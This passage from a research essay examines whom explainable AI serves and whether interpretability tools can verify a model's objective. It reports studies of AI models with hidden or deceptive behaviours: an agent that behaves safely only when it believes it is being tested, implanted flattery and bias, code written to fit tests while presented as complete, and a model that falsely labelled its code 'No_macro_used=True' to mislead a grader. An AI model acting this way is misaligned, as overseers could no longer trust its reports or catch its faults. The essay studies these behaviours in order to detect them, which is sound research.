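A supporter can reply that the same examination also finds faults other than hidden objectives. Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with agents that cross a grid containing deadly lava. Blue guardrails surround the safe bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but appear only half the time in real use. A robust agent avoids the lava either way. A brittle agent depends on the guardrails and fails without them. A conditional agent treats missing guardrails as a sign that the test is over and takes a risky shortcut to save steps. All three behave safely in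 the tests. Only the conditional agent has anything like a hidden objective, but somebody needs to find the brittle one too.

This reply widens the case for verification but does not cover harms that developers intended or outsiders cause. The lender would still owe explanations to the people discussed in earlier sections in those cases.

### Whether "objective" means anything definite

A language model may have no single objective to find. It might defer to raters on payslips but not on bank statements, or imitate different kinds of writer depending on the prompt. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) gives researchers a checklist for avoiding careless claims about a model's objectives. They should define terms like "deception" by observable criteria, list two to five other explanations for the behaviour, such as role-play or confusion, and avoid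 the language of intent unless they have causal evidence about the model's mechanism. By this standard, a researcher who saw the payslip assistant approve a skilled forgery couldn't yet say that the assistant aimed to please raters, because it might have been following an instruction not to accuse applicants without visible proof.

The formal argument holds despite this objection, because it requires only that something determines how a model behaves outside D and that tests within D don't reveal it. Santos-Grueiro takes no position on whether what differs between two models is a goal, a set of preferences or a list of rules. The checklist also gives researchers a reason to examine a model's internals, since behaviour alone wouldn't justify claims about intent. In the forum discussion, the overview's author suggested that insight into internals could help people design safer models without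 asking what a model "desires".

The objection is more damaging to the idea of a scan that identifies a model's aims. If the assistant follows different rules for payslips and bank statements, the auditor has no single aim to report. She would have to describe its behaviour for each kind of document and could easily miss one.

### Whether behavioural tests are enough

Testers can also make D much larger and more realistic. *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (2026) argues for tests that examine a system's behaviour as well as its scores. It presents these tests as a complement to mechanistic work, because they can identify a pattern whose mechanism other researchers then investigate. Barez and colleagues also call behavioural testing essential because it is fast and cheap, and they want developers to combine it with the study of internals. They report that the field hasn't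 agreed whether mechanistic understanding would still be necessary if developers could guarantee safety another way.

Santos-Grueiro's mathematics is somewhat encouraging for testers, because it shows that the harder it is for a model to distinguish a test from real use, the less it can hide by behaving differently in tests. Suppose half of an assistant's sessions are tests, and a clue lets it tell tests from real use with 60% accuracy. The clue carries about 0.02 nats of information (a nat is a unit like the bit, but about 1.44 times as large). The probability of any behaviour can then differ between tests and real use by at most √(2 × 0.02), or 20 percentage points. An assistant that misbehaved whenever the clue pointed to real use would do so in 60% of real sessions, but also in 40% of tests.

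This protection depends on testers recognising misbehaviour, which the lender's raters can't do with skilled forgeries. It is also weak against rare faults. The assistant that aims to be rated correct calls 92.8% of the payslips in D genuine (900 of 970), and 93.0% in real use (930 of every 1,000). A manager who compared the two figures would see almost no change, although the assistant was passing every skilled forgery it received.

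## Whom explainable AI served in practice

Biecek and Samek judged from review articles that researchers neglect developers. But researchers can write about patients and loan applicants while engineers use most of their tools. Testing the claim that explainable AI mostly served lay people and institutions therefore requires answering four separate questions: whom researchers meant to serve, who used their methods, whom the methods were tested on, and what people used them for.

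### Whom researchers meant to serve

Public statements of explainable AI's purpose mostly concern people other than its developers. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) traces the term XAI to work by van Lent and colleagues on small-unit military tactics. Ideally, an XAI system would "present the user with an easily understood chain of reasoning". The Brookings commentary *Explainability won't save AI* compares three later lists of goals. DARPA wanted people working with a system to know when it would succeed and how it would behave in future. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wanted to give users confidence, guard against bias, meet regulations and preserve people's agency. A 2018 survey published by IEEE listed controlling systems, improving them and learning from them.

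The EU duties discussed earlier are likewise owed to outsiders: affected people, authorities and the organisations that deploy a system. A company's own engineers have no comparable right.

Lay people had little say in whom explainable AI served because, as Preece and colleagues noted, users rarely contribute to the literature. Lawyers and politicians do contribute, so institutions could at least say what they wanted, but loan applicants had to rely on others to guess what they wanted.

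Researchers describing their own projects put outsiders lower as an audience. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, most of them academics, about a recent project that used explanations. Respondents could name several audiences and goals.

| Intended audience | Respondents | Goal | Respondents |
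|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning researchers and practitioners | 21 | Understanding patterns in data | 20 |
| Experts in other fields | 17 | Enhancing trust | 20 |
| Non-experts | 10 | Debugging and improving models | 18 |
| | | Complying with regulations | 3 |

The sample is small, but it suggests that the claim about lay and institutional readers fits research programmes and laws better than it fits individual projects.

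### Who used the methods

The main evidence on use comes from *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020), which drew on interviews with about fifty people at about thirty organizations.

About twenty of these people were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explainability tools. Most struggled to work out why their models performed badly on certain inputs. One had a model with 60 input variables and suspected that five might work just as well. Others wanted a warning when incoming data drifted from the training data. They also hoped explanations would help them answer customers' complaints and get models through the internal audits that regulators require of financial companies.

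The other thirty or so interviewees, at roughly twenty organizations, described methods already in use. Explanations went most often to machine learning engineers and research scientists, followed by domain experts such as loan officers and content moderators. The most common method was feature importance (also called feature attribution), usually using Shapley values, which SHAP approximates. Nobody reported deploying a global method, though some had studied them in research. Bhatt and colleagues give eight examples of local explanations in use.

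| What the model did | Explanation | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted loan repayment | Feature importance | Loan officers |
| Assessed insurance risk | Feature importance | Risk analysts |
| Flagged malicious reviews | Feature importance | Content moderators |
| Distributed cash | Feature importance | Engineers |
| Detected smiles | Feature importance | Engineers |
| Judged the sentiment of posts | Feature importance | Quality-assurance engineers |
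| Checked applications for Medicare, a US public health insurance programme | Counterfactual | Engineers |
| Detected objects in images | Smallest change that fools the model | Quality-assurance engineers |

Engineers receive the explanations in five of the table's eight examples. In the other three, the recipients are employees who use a model's output or assess its risks, so institutions got some benefit. None of the examples has affected people as recipients. Bhatt and colleagues use "end user" both for people who act on an output and for people it affects, but their finding that companies rarely showed explanations to end users applies mainly to affected people, since loan officers and moderators did receive them.

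The organization with the Medicare model hoped to show applicants the errors in their forms and how to correct them. Its engineers could also use the counterfactuals to compare models, by measuring how much an input had to change on average before the output changed.

These interviews are biased, because about half of the thirty interviewees were research scientists or engineers and the rest were executives or professors who had advised companies. Someone who interviewed loan officers might have heard more about explanations for loan officers. But most of the organizations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for the industry. Its members are probably keener than most companies to explain themselves to the public, yet they mostly did not do so.

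### Why companies kept explanations to themselves

Some of the reasons were technical. One insurance organization wanted to show drivers which past drivers had most influenced the price of their policy, but the calculation took too long, and the most influential records were outliers that affected everyone's price. Others found it hard to generate counterfactuals that a person could achieve. Three organizations raised privacy concerns, since explanations can reveal information about the model or the people in its training data. More generally, organizations had no settled way of deciding why they wanted an explanation.

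Another reason was that explanations often conflicted with domain experts' judgment, partly because models had learned correlations with no causal basis. Some organizations therefore had experts vet explanations before showing them to anyone else. This is sensible if the explanation method is at fault, but if the model is at fault, the expert may be withholding what a declined applicant needs to know. Nauta and colleagues point out that nobody can tell which is at fault from the explanation alone, because a strange explanation may accurately describe a strange model.

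Incentives came up at a later workshop with 33 developers, designers, lawyers and policymakers, which Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues (2020) describe in *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders*. A participant from a financial institution said that data scientists weren't asking for training in explanation methods because they would deal with the subject only when they had to. The paper also states without qualification that explainable machine learning does not serve transparency for outsiders, but it cites the earlier interviews for this, so the claim shouldn't count as a second measurement.

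### Interviews since 2024

Companies have since built many products on language models, which might have changed who gets explanations. *Understanding Stakeholders' Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain* (Balayn, Corti and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 71 people connected with ten private organizations. Developers, researchers and quality assessors wanted technical information to choose models, debug systems and spot potential harms. Product managers and designers were more concerned with what to tell customers, sometimes to win their support for a product. Some participants thought explainability was mainly useful to end users and to organizations deploying a system, so the idea that explanations are for outsiders is common inside companies too. However, the interviews were more about what people wanted than what anyone had deployed.

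Engineers aren't necessarily satisfied with current explanation methods. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people from industry and academia who worked on explaining language systems, and 73% of them reported low satisfaction with current methods. But in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 26 of the 34 respondents said that explanations had helped them at least moderately, though 15 had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to end users. The two groups answered different questions, and Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part.

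The clearest exception to the 2020 pattern is in news. Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product staff at nine news organizations about the systems that recommend articles. They note that research on explaining recommendations has focused on end users and overlooked the people who build the systems. Yet readers got very little explanation. One interviewee said that only one person, a student, had contacted the organization about its recommender in the first year. Another thought newsrooms feared complaints from readers and preferred not to "poke the bear".

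None of the nine organizations explicitly reported using explainability algorithms, even internally. Engineers debugged largely by hand, for example by picking a few users and checking what the system had recommended to them. When asked about feature attribution, a product manager said the engineers "probably use everything", which is weak evidence that they did use it. Three organizations had internal dashboards that helped editors see what the recommender was doing, so the main beneficiaries in those newsrooms were still people inside the organization. Kareem and colleagues think their results echo the 2020 interviews. The results do match on the lack of explanations for the public, but these engineers had hardly adopted explainability methods either. Other industries may differ, because news recommendation carries lower stakes than credit or medicine, and two of the nine organizations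 didn't personalize their recommendations at all.

### On whom researchers tested the methods

Researchers could have served outsiders indirectly by testing explanations on them before anyone deployed anything. Several groups have counted how often this happened.

Miller and colleagues, who wanted explanations designed around how people explain things to each other, checked 23 items on a reading list for a 2017 workshop. They excluded one, a survey of psychological research, and judged five others off topic. Of the remaining 17, three were reviews or position papers with nothing to test. Four of the other 14 (29%) had evaluations based on data from human behaviour. Later accounts sometimes get this wrong. For example, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) write in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* that none of the 23 included empirical testing, and describe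 the reading list as papers published at the workshop.

Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve major conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked reasonable. About 22% included a user study, and 23% of those studies used domain experts, so about one paper in twenty tested its method with experts. Evaluation improved over the period, with more quantitative tests and fewer papers that relied on anecdotes, but the share with user studies stayed at around 20%.

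The 0.7% figure comes from Suh and colleagues. With a librarian's help, they found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database. They searched the titles and abstracts for phrases that suggested human evaluation, which left 253 papers. They read these, excluded 16 as off topic, and found a human study in 128 of the other 237, or 0.7% of the original 18,254.

This figure is rough and probably far too low. The search looked for a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview". The list did not include "study", so the search would have missed a human evaluation that the abstract called only a "user study". It would also have missed any experiment described only in the main text. The total of 18,254 is also too broad, because a paper needed only a phrase like "explainable AI" in its title or abstract to be included. It could include a paper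 that used SHAP to find out what drives flooding and proposed no method to test.

Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%. Other counts suggest the error could be larger. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to review 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences, and about 11% claimed to include a user study. In a small sample of checks, the model's answers matched the researchers' 88% of the time.

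By Suh and colleagues' counts, 128 of the 237 papers on topic, or 54%, contained a human study. But all 237 already used the language of human evaluation in their titles or abstracts, so the figure does not mean that researchers test half of all explanation methods on people.

| Count | Papers | Share with a test on people |
|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | 14 papers on a reading list, after exclusions | 29% |
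| Nauta and colleagues | 312 papers introducing a method | 22% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 papers at three machine learning conferences | 11% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers from a keyword search | At least 0.7% |

The differences between rows don't show a decline, because each group counted different papers by different rules. Machine learning conferences also tend to give low counts, since studies with people are more common in human-computer interaction research. Still, all the counts are well below half of the papers reviewed.

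Many of the tests were also weak. Of the 128 papers Suh and colleagues reviewed, 13 didn't report how many people took part. Many of the 128 used students in place of the doctors, pilots or security experts meant to use the system. Some evaluations amounted to asking people whether they found the output explainable, yes or no.

Engineers may not have benefited from this testing any more than other groups did. Nauta and colleagues divided user studies into those with domain experts and those with lay people, and none of the four counts includes a separate figure for developers. Engineers' widespread use of the methods therefore does not prove that the methods work for them.

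### What engineers did with the explanations

The engineers Bhatt and colleagues interviewed used explanations mostly to debug models and sanity-check them before release. One organization had trained a model to detect raised cheeks in videos of drivers' faces. Heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect an output, showed that the model was relying on the mouth, because people who raise their cheeks are often smiling. An engineer can use that finding to fix the model. But the organization couldn't extend the method to 100 million frames, and its vice president of AI said that heatmaps combined across videos contained little information.

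Another organization worked with lenders. Before a credit model went live, risk analysts reviewed its Shapley values to check that it relied on the inputs a human would use. At the invented lender, such a review could well catch the postcode flag, if the analysts objected to it. It would be much less useful against the payslip assistant that aims to be rated correct, because an attribution for a crude forgery could highlight exactly what an expert would look at.

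Checks of this kind test whether an explanation is plausible, and engineers often have no better method. Among Moshkovitz and colleagues' 34 respondents, 15 compared explanations with expert knowledge and 12 used a quantitative measure. Five did no check and assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations. Fifteen said they hadn't known how to check an explanation's quality.

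The claim that explainable AI served lay and institutional readers therefore accurately describes its public aims and what the law demands, but its main users were engineers. They wanted to know why a model had produced a particular output, or whether the model looked sensible enough to release. Answers to those questions are of limited help to safety researchers, because verifying a model's objective requires an account of the whole model that also holds for inputs nobody has tried.

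Research has moved further toward mechanistic interpretability than practice has. About 19% of the 617 conference papers were mainly about it, and slightly fewer were mainly about feature attribution. In the survey, 24 of the 34 respondents had used or studied feature attribution in their project, and four had used or studied mechanistic interpretability.

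## Whether one explanation can serve several kinds of reader

Engineers received most of the explanations that companies produced, but this would matter less if somebody could translate them for everyone else. A lender could then write one accurate account of each decision and give the applicant, the loan officer and the regulator each a version of it. Martens and colleagues doubt that this is easy, arguing that detail useful to developers may overwhelm end users, while a version simple enough for end users may not satisfy a regulator.

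### An explanation in layers

Preece and colleagues proposed, for their four communities, a single "explanation object" with three layers. Their example is a wildlife monitoring system that has labelled a picture "gorilla".

| Layer | Contents | Main readers | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Links to the model's internal states | Developers and theorists | A map of the parts of the picture that most affected the label |
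| Justification | A post-hoc account of how the input relates to the output | Developers and users | Notes identifying gorilla features in those parts |
| Assurance | Post-hoc evidence that refers to policies the system should follow | Users and ethicists | Pictures of people that the system does not label "gorilla" |

Each layer links to the one below it. If the map highlights the animal's face, the notes can mention the face. If it highlights the leaves behind the animal, an honest annotator can't cite any feature of the gorilla, and the user learns that the system may have got the label right by luck.

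The assurance layer contains evidence that nobody could work out from the other two layers. One picture of a gorilla doesn't show how the system labels people. Somebody has to run the system on pictures of people, which they will do only if they have already thought of the mistake. At the invented lender, the equivalent evidence is a pair of applications that differ only in postcode and score 1.2 and 0.6. The lender would have no reason to include that pair unless it had a policy against penalising postcodes. Producing a layered explanation is therefore more a matter of gathering separate pieces of evidence than of translating one account.

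Preece and colleagues suggested this but did not test it on readers. They also warned that many methods for producing such maps are unstable or unreliable, which is a serious problem because the other layers depend on the maps.

### Rewriting for each reader

Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are You Explaining To?*, built XstrAI, a system that rewrites the same feature attributions for clinicians, patients and data scientists. They trained one model to predict diabetes and another to predict stroke, then used SHAP to produce the attributions.

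For every case, XstrAI stores the prediction, the input values, the SHAP values and some rules about which claims are allowed in a fixed record called an ExplanationCard, so all three versions start from the same evidence. Language models take three roles. The Framer plans the order, tone and cautions, the Narrator writes the text, and the Reviewer checks it against the card. The Reviewer checks for invented facts, effects described in the wrong direction, claims about causes or treatment, and language that doesn't suit the reader. It can send the text back for revision at most twice. In one stroke case, the Narrator listed hypertension and gender among the reasons for a positive prediction, although both had pushed the prediction the other way. The Reviewer scored the draft 2 out of 5 and sent it back.

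One part of the evaluation measured the texts themselves, including how well they matched the card. The other used three language models from other families and 15 people as outside judges.

The model judges identified the intended reader in all 208 cases. They also ranked 14 versions of each explanation, most of them produced by simpler systems. XstrAI came first for clinicians and patients but third for data scientists, behind two set-ups that gave a language model a single prompt specifying the reader. The judges agreed much less about the texts for clinicians, scoring 0.34 for diabetes and 0.45 for stroke on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with at least 0.82 for the other two audiences.

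The 15 people were five medical specialists, five data scientists and five lay people standing in for patients. The medical specialists gave the texts 4.7 out of 5 for understandability and 4.1 for trust, and the lay people gave 4.2 and 3.0. Each group saw only the texts XstrAI produced for its own audience, so these scores can't show whether people preferred XstrAI to anything else. The survey asked people whether they felt they had understood the texts, but did not test their understanding.

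The measurements of the texts reveal more about what gets lost. A language model extracted the claims in each text, and the researchers compared those claims with the card. A score of 1 means complete agreement.

| Text | Input values | Direction of each input's effect | Order of importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| XstrAI, for clinicians | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| XstrAI, for data scientists | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.988 |
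| XstrAI, for patients | 0.000 | 0.698 | 0.789 |
| Single prompt, for patients (Qwen model) | 0.782 | 0.992 | 0.961 |
| Single prompt, for patients (Gemma model) | 0.972 | 0.991 | 0.891 |

XstrAI deliberately leaves the values out of patients' texts, which explains the zero. The score for direction is more worrying. Vague wording may explain some of the shortfall, since the measure seems to count missing information as a mismatch. But the patient texts from the single prompts preserved nearly all the directions, so writing for patients doesn't have to cause this loss. The model judges still ranked XstrAI's patient texts above those from both single prompts. If developers tune a system to score well with such judges, its texts could become less faithful to the evidence as its scores improve.

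The change in order is also deliberate. On average, XstrAI moved inputs that a patient could change, such as body mass index, up by 0.62 places and others, such as age, down by 0.31. Musicco and colleagues consider this a legitimate way to adapt an explanation.

Under the same policy, the declined loan applicant's letter could mislead her even if every sentence in it were true. Relative to the average applicant, her income counts for −0.50, her postcode for −0.45 and her missed payment for −0.40. A letter that listed the things she can change first and left out the numbers would put her postcode last and hide that it counted almost as much as her income.

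### One record with several answers

*Explanation for Whom?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues against both looking for a single better explanation and making a separate one for each audience. A developer and a regulator can study the same attribution chart and disagree about whether it explains anything, because a chart can be faithful to the model without answering a particular reader's question.

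The paper traces this problem to philosophy's deductive-nomological account of explanation, which holds that people explain an event by deriving it from general laws and particular circumstances. A correct derivation can still answer a different why-question from the one a person asked.

The proposed solution is "hospitality". A hospitable record contains a labelled answer to each of several legitimate questions about one decision and shows where the answers differ. For the declined applicant, such a record might look like this.

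| Question | Answer | Divergence to mark |
|---|---|---|
| How could she get the loan? | Clear the missed payment, which raises her score to 1.4 | The postcode flag also lowered her score, though this answer leaves it in place |
| Why did the lender decline her but approve an otherwise identical neighbour? | The postcode flag, since the neighbour scores 1.2 | The missed payment plays no part, because both of them have one |
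| What rule did the lender apply? | The formula and the cut-off of 1.0 | The formula includes both inputs but gives no reason for using either |

An applicant who read only the first row would get the useful advice and also learn about the postcode. In that respect the record is better than a text that mentions the postcode only at the end. But the record is also longer, and less selective than people expect an explanation to be. Somebody must also decide which questions are legitimate, and if the lender decides, it may well leave out the second row.

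### How much the reader changes the rating

*XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for translation. The language model GPT-5.4 played a machine learning developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user, and rated explanations from five methods on several qualities, from 1 to 7. With 9,988 ratings for each quality, even a trivial difference between roles can be statistically significant, so the size of the difference is more informative.

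They measured it with ω² (omega squared), which estimates how much of the variation in ratings is associated with one factor, such as the role. In its standard form,

ω² = (B − (k − 1)m) / (T + m)

B is the variation between the groups' average ratings, T is the total variation, k is the number of groups, and m is the average variation within a group. Subtracting (k − 1)m removes the differences expected from chance alone. ω² is 1 if role fully determines the rating and about 0 if role makes no difference. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues used a version that allows some groups' ratings to be more spread out than others'.

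| Quality | ω² for the role | ω² for the explanation method |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | 0.711 | 0.189 |
| Clarity | 0.596 | 0.109 |
| Help in deciding what to do | 0.467 | 0.323 |
| Faithfulness | 0.071 | 0.869 |

These figures suggest that an engineer could choose the method that describes the model most faithfully, and a writer could then adapt the wording without making the explanation less faithful.

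However, the readers in this comparison were one language model playing four roles. The prompt for the end user described someone with no technical background who wanted "a clear, simple explanation", which partly explains why the model found attribution scores less simple in that role than in the developer's.

The faithfulness ratings have a different weakness, which is that GPT-5.4 could not inspect the model being explained. It saw each explanation with some context, including the name of the method, and may have been repeating what people generally write about SHAP. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues compared its ratings with a more direct test, which removes the inputs an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the prediction changes. The correlation was only −0.13. The ratings did correlate strongly with how stable explanations were under small changes to the input, though this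 may be partly because SHAP scored higher than a rival method, LIME, on both measures.

The researchers also asked 48 people to rate six explanations of a single case. For the four text-only explanations, average human and model ratings had a correlation of 0.69. This comparison combined all the roles the model played, so it doesn't confirm that real developers and end users differ as the simulated ones did.

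### Perceived and measured understanding

People report understanding more when a language model explains a chart to them. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts for seven scenarios, including credit risk and faulty circuit boards. Everyone saw each chart both with and without a written explanation from GPT-5.6 Sol. With the explanation, average agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01.

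These figures measure perceived understanding. Nobody tested whether the participants understood the models, and Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the texts may have created an "illusion" of understanding. Their statistical analysis linked nearly all of the increase in trust to the increase in perceived understanding. This could happen because people trusted the models more once they understood them better, or because a sensible-sounding text raised both ratings.

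Some texts also added information that was not in the chart. The text for the circuit boards mentioned that heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% in an earlier study, which is a good reason to trust the system whether or not a reader understands it. This scenario had the largest gain in perceived understanding, 0.53 points.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people saw either raw SHAP output or a story that a language model had written from it. The stories tended to greatly improve people's objective understanding of how the explained model reasoned, but they didn't change how often people's decisions agreed with that model's.

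Marusich and colleagues asked 320 people to judge whether someone earned above a certain income or whether a student passed a course. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, and most also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. None of the explanations significantly changed people's accuracy, but people followed the predictions more often with a neutral explanation than with none. An exploratory analysis found that explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. Because GPT-4o was explaining its own predictions, the experiment is evidence about fluent explanations in general and might not apply to a careful translation of SHAP values.

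Even a perfect translation wouldn't make the prediction correct. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give a faithful account of the reasoning that led it to a wrong answer. Readers who find the account convincing may be less likely to notice the mistake.

Adding new content to an explanation may help more than improving its wording. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 people difficult science and mathematics problems with an AI system's answers, half of which were wrong. The participants had finished high school but mostly couldn't solve such problems themselves. The table gives results for three of the five groups. The last column is calculated from the other results and is approximate.

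| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| An argument that the answer was correct | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Each group had only 25 people, so the exact figures are uncertain. But of the two explanations, only the two-sided one made people accept fewer wrong answers. It required a language model to come up with objections, which a translator working only from the one-sided argument could not have supplied.

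### Readers with opposing interests

The same limit applies when the writer of the original explanation wants to hide something. Martens and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that crashes. In its published explanation, the manufacturer blames poor road conditions and human error and leaves out the car's delayed braking. The causes it gives may be correct. But even if someone translated the explanation well for passengers, journalists and accident investigators, none of them would learn about the delayed braking from it.

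Sometimes a company has a good reason to leave things out. In another of their examples, a credit card company tells customers why it flagged a payment as possible fraud, such as that the amount was exactly $500. This helps an honest customer understand the delay, but a fraudster also learns from it to avoid round amounts. Clearer writing would help both of them, so the company has to decide who may see which facts. A hospitable record would face the same problem if everyone could read all of it.

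### Following the links back

A supporter of layered explanations can reply that lay readers don't have to check what they are told, as long as an expert can. The applicant's lawyer could hire someone to trace "clear the missed payment" back to the attributions and then to the formula, where the postcode flag is visible. Secrecy need not prevent this, because in CK's case the Court of Justice allowed for an authority or court to see material that the company could withhold from her.

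XstrAI keeps the card, the plan, the drafts and the reviews, so an expert could compare any patient's text with the evidence behind it. Musicco and colleagues made this kind of comparison in their measurements and found the missing directions. But these records help only if someone competent makes the comparison. XstrAI's own Reviewer had already checked the patients' texts for faithfulness to the SHAP values, and the texts still averaged only 0.698 for direction.

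An expert can also follow the links only as far as the bottom layer, which in XstrAI is a set of SHAP values. The expert can use these values to spot a bad translation, but not to tell whether the attributions represent the model accurately.

The payslip assistants are a harder case. Both could produce the same attribution map for a crude forgery, so an expert could confirm every link from the loan officer's plain sentence down to that map and still not know which assistant the lender has. To find out, she would need a bottom layer that covers the model's internal calculation. The lender could simplify that account for the loan officer, but nobody could reconstruct it from the simplified version. The choice of recipient therefore still matters, because the bottom layer has to meet the expert's needs first. Natural language autoencoders, which put a model's internal activity into words, might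 supply part of that layer, but the expert would also have to check their translation.

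## Whether looking inside a model shows an auditor what it is optimizing

Putting the auditor's needs first makes sense only if the auditor's tools work. Researchers test the tools by giving a model a hidden behaviour that it doesn't readily admit to, then asking an investigator who doesn't know the behaviour to find it. Because the researchers know the answer, they can score the investigator and see which tools help.

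*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier exercise in which three of four human teams detected a hidden objective. A human team can do the exercise only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator, which can start afresh every time.

### AuditBench

The benchmark has 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours. The behaviours include flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and answering an impossible programming problem with code that only produces the answers the tests expect, while presenting it as a complete solution. Each behaviour appears in four models because the researchers implanted it in two ways, with documents describing it or with conversations demonstrating it, and gave each version either weaker or stronger training against admitting it.

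The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller language models. It could always chat with the target model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had an extra tool. It finished each run with ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them was right. This rule is generous, because someone auditing a real model would still have to work out which of the ten guesses, if any, was right. Each configuration had 896 runs, 16 per model.

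| Investigator's tools | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and one of the three best black-box tools | 51.6%, 53.2% and 58.0% |
| Chat and reports from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Chat and honesty steering, which alters activations to make a model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools all use a helper model to write many varied prompts and collect the target's answers. None of them looks inside the target. Simpler versions without the helper did no better than chat.

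The effect of white-box tools depended on how the researchers had made the target. The table gives the average for five such tools.

| Behaviour implanted with | Training against admitting it | Effect of adding a white-box tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Demonstrations | Weaker | Success stayed at about 34% |
| Documents | Stronger | Success fell by 3.5 percentage points |
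| Demonstrations | Stronger | Success fell by 3.8 percentage points |

On the hardest class of model, shown in the last row, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and the best added only 2.1 points. This is discouraging for the verification argument, because a model that won't reveal its behaviour in conversation is the kind an auditor would want to look inside.

### Evidence that the investigator didn't use

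Some tools gave informative results when the researchers tested them separately but didn't help the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the investigator ignored a tool, and it left one black-box tool unused in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Other tools distracted the investigator. Models under honesty steering often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

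The investigator also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. In the model that writes code to fit the tests, sparse autoencoders found features related to the format of competitive programming problems. The investigator then asked generic questions about puzzles and coding, whereas an experienced engineer might have tried giving the model an impossible problem.

White-box tools did sometimes help the investigator. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. With chat alone, the investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs on one version of the model. With sparse autoencoders, it found this in 8, because features about AI governance led it to ask about policy. But two black-box tools did better, succeeding in 15 of 16 runs.

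These results may depend as much on the investigator as on the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve, and think more work on presenting the tools' output would help. Raw output from white-box tools was too long and noisy for the investigator to use until the researchers had filtered it several times.

### Turning activations into text

A tool that wrote its findings in plain English might be easier to use. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced one at Anthropic in May 2026. An activation is a list of numbers that represents a model's internal state at one point in a text. The tool uses two modified copies of the model to turn activations into words and back. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor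 sees only the description and tries to recover the activation, producing an estimate ĥ. The reconstruction loss is the average squared distance between the two:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Training adjusts both copies to reduce L. To score the result, the researchers compare L with V, the loss from always guessing the average activation:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − L / V

If always guessing the average gave a loss of 10 and the reconstructor's loss was 3, the score would be 0.7. The tools for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

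The formula doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. The researchers kept the description readable by first training the verbalizer on summaries written by another Claude model, and then penalising it for drifting from that style. In some early runs without this initial training, the text became garbled while the score kept rising.

Anthropic used the tool on its own models before release. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of that language long before it switched. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples with the question translated into English but the answer left in the original language.

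Another case resembles the invented payslip assistant that also works out whether a rater would notice a forgery. Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without macros, but it used one and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its code. Descriptions of its activations referred to a grader and treated the line as a way to mislead it, although the model's written output contained no such reasoning. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports similar signs during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, in cases where the prompt didn't mention grading. An auditor would want to know about either case, though reasoning about a grader on a few tasks doesn't establish what a model aims at in general.

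### A search for a hidden objective

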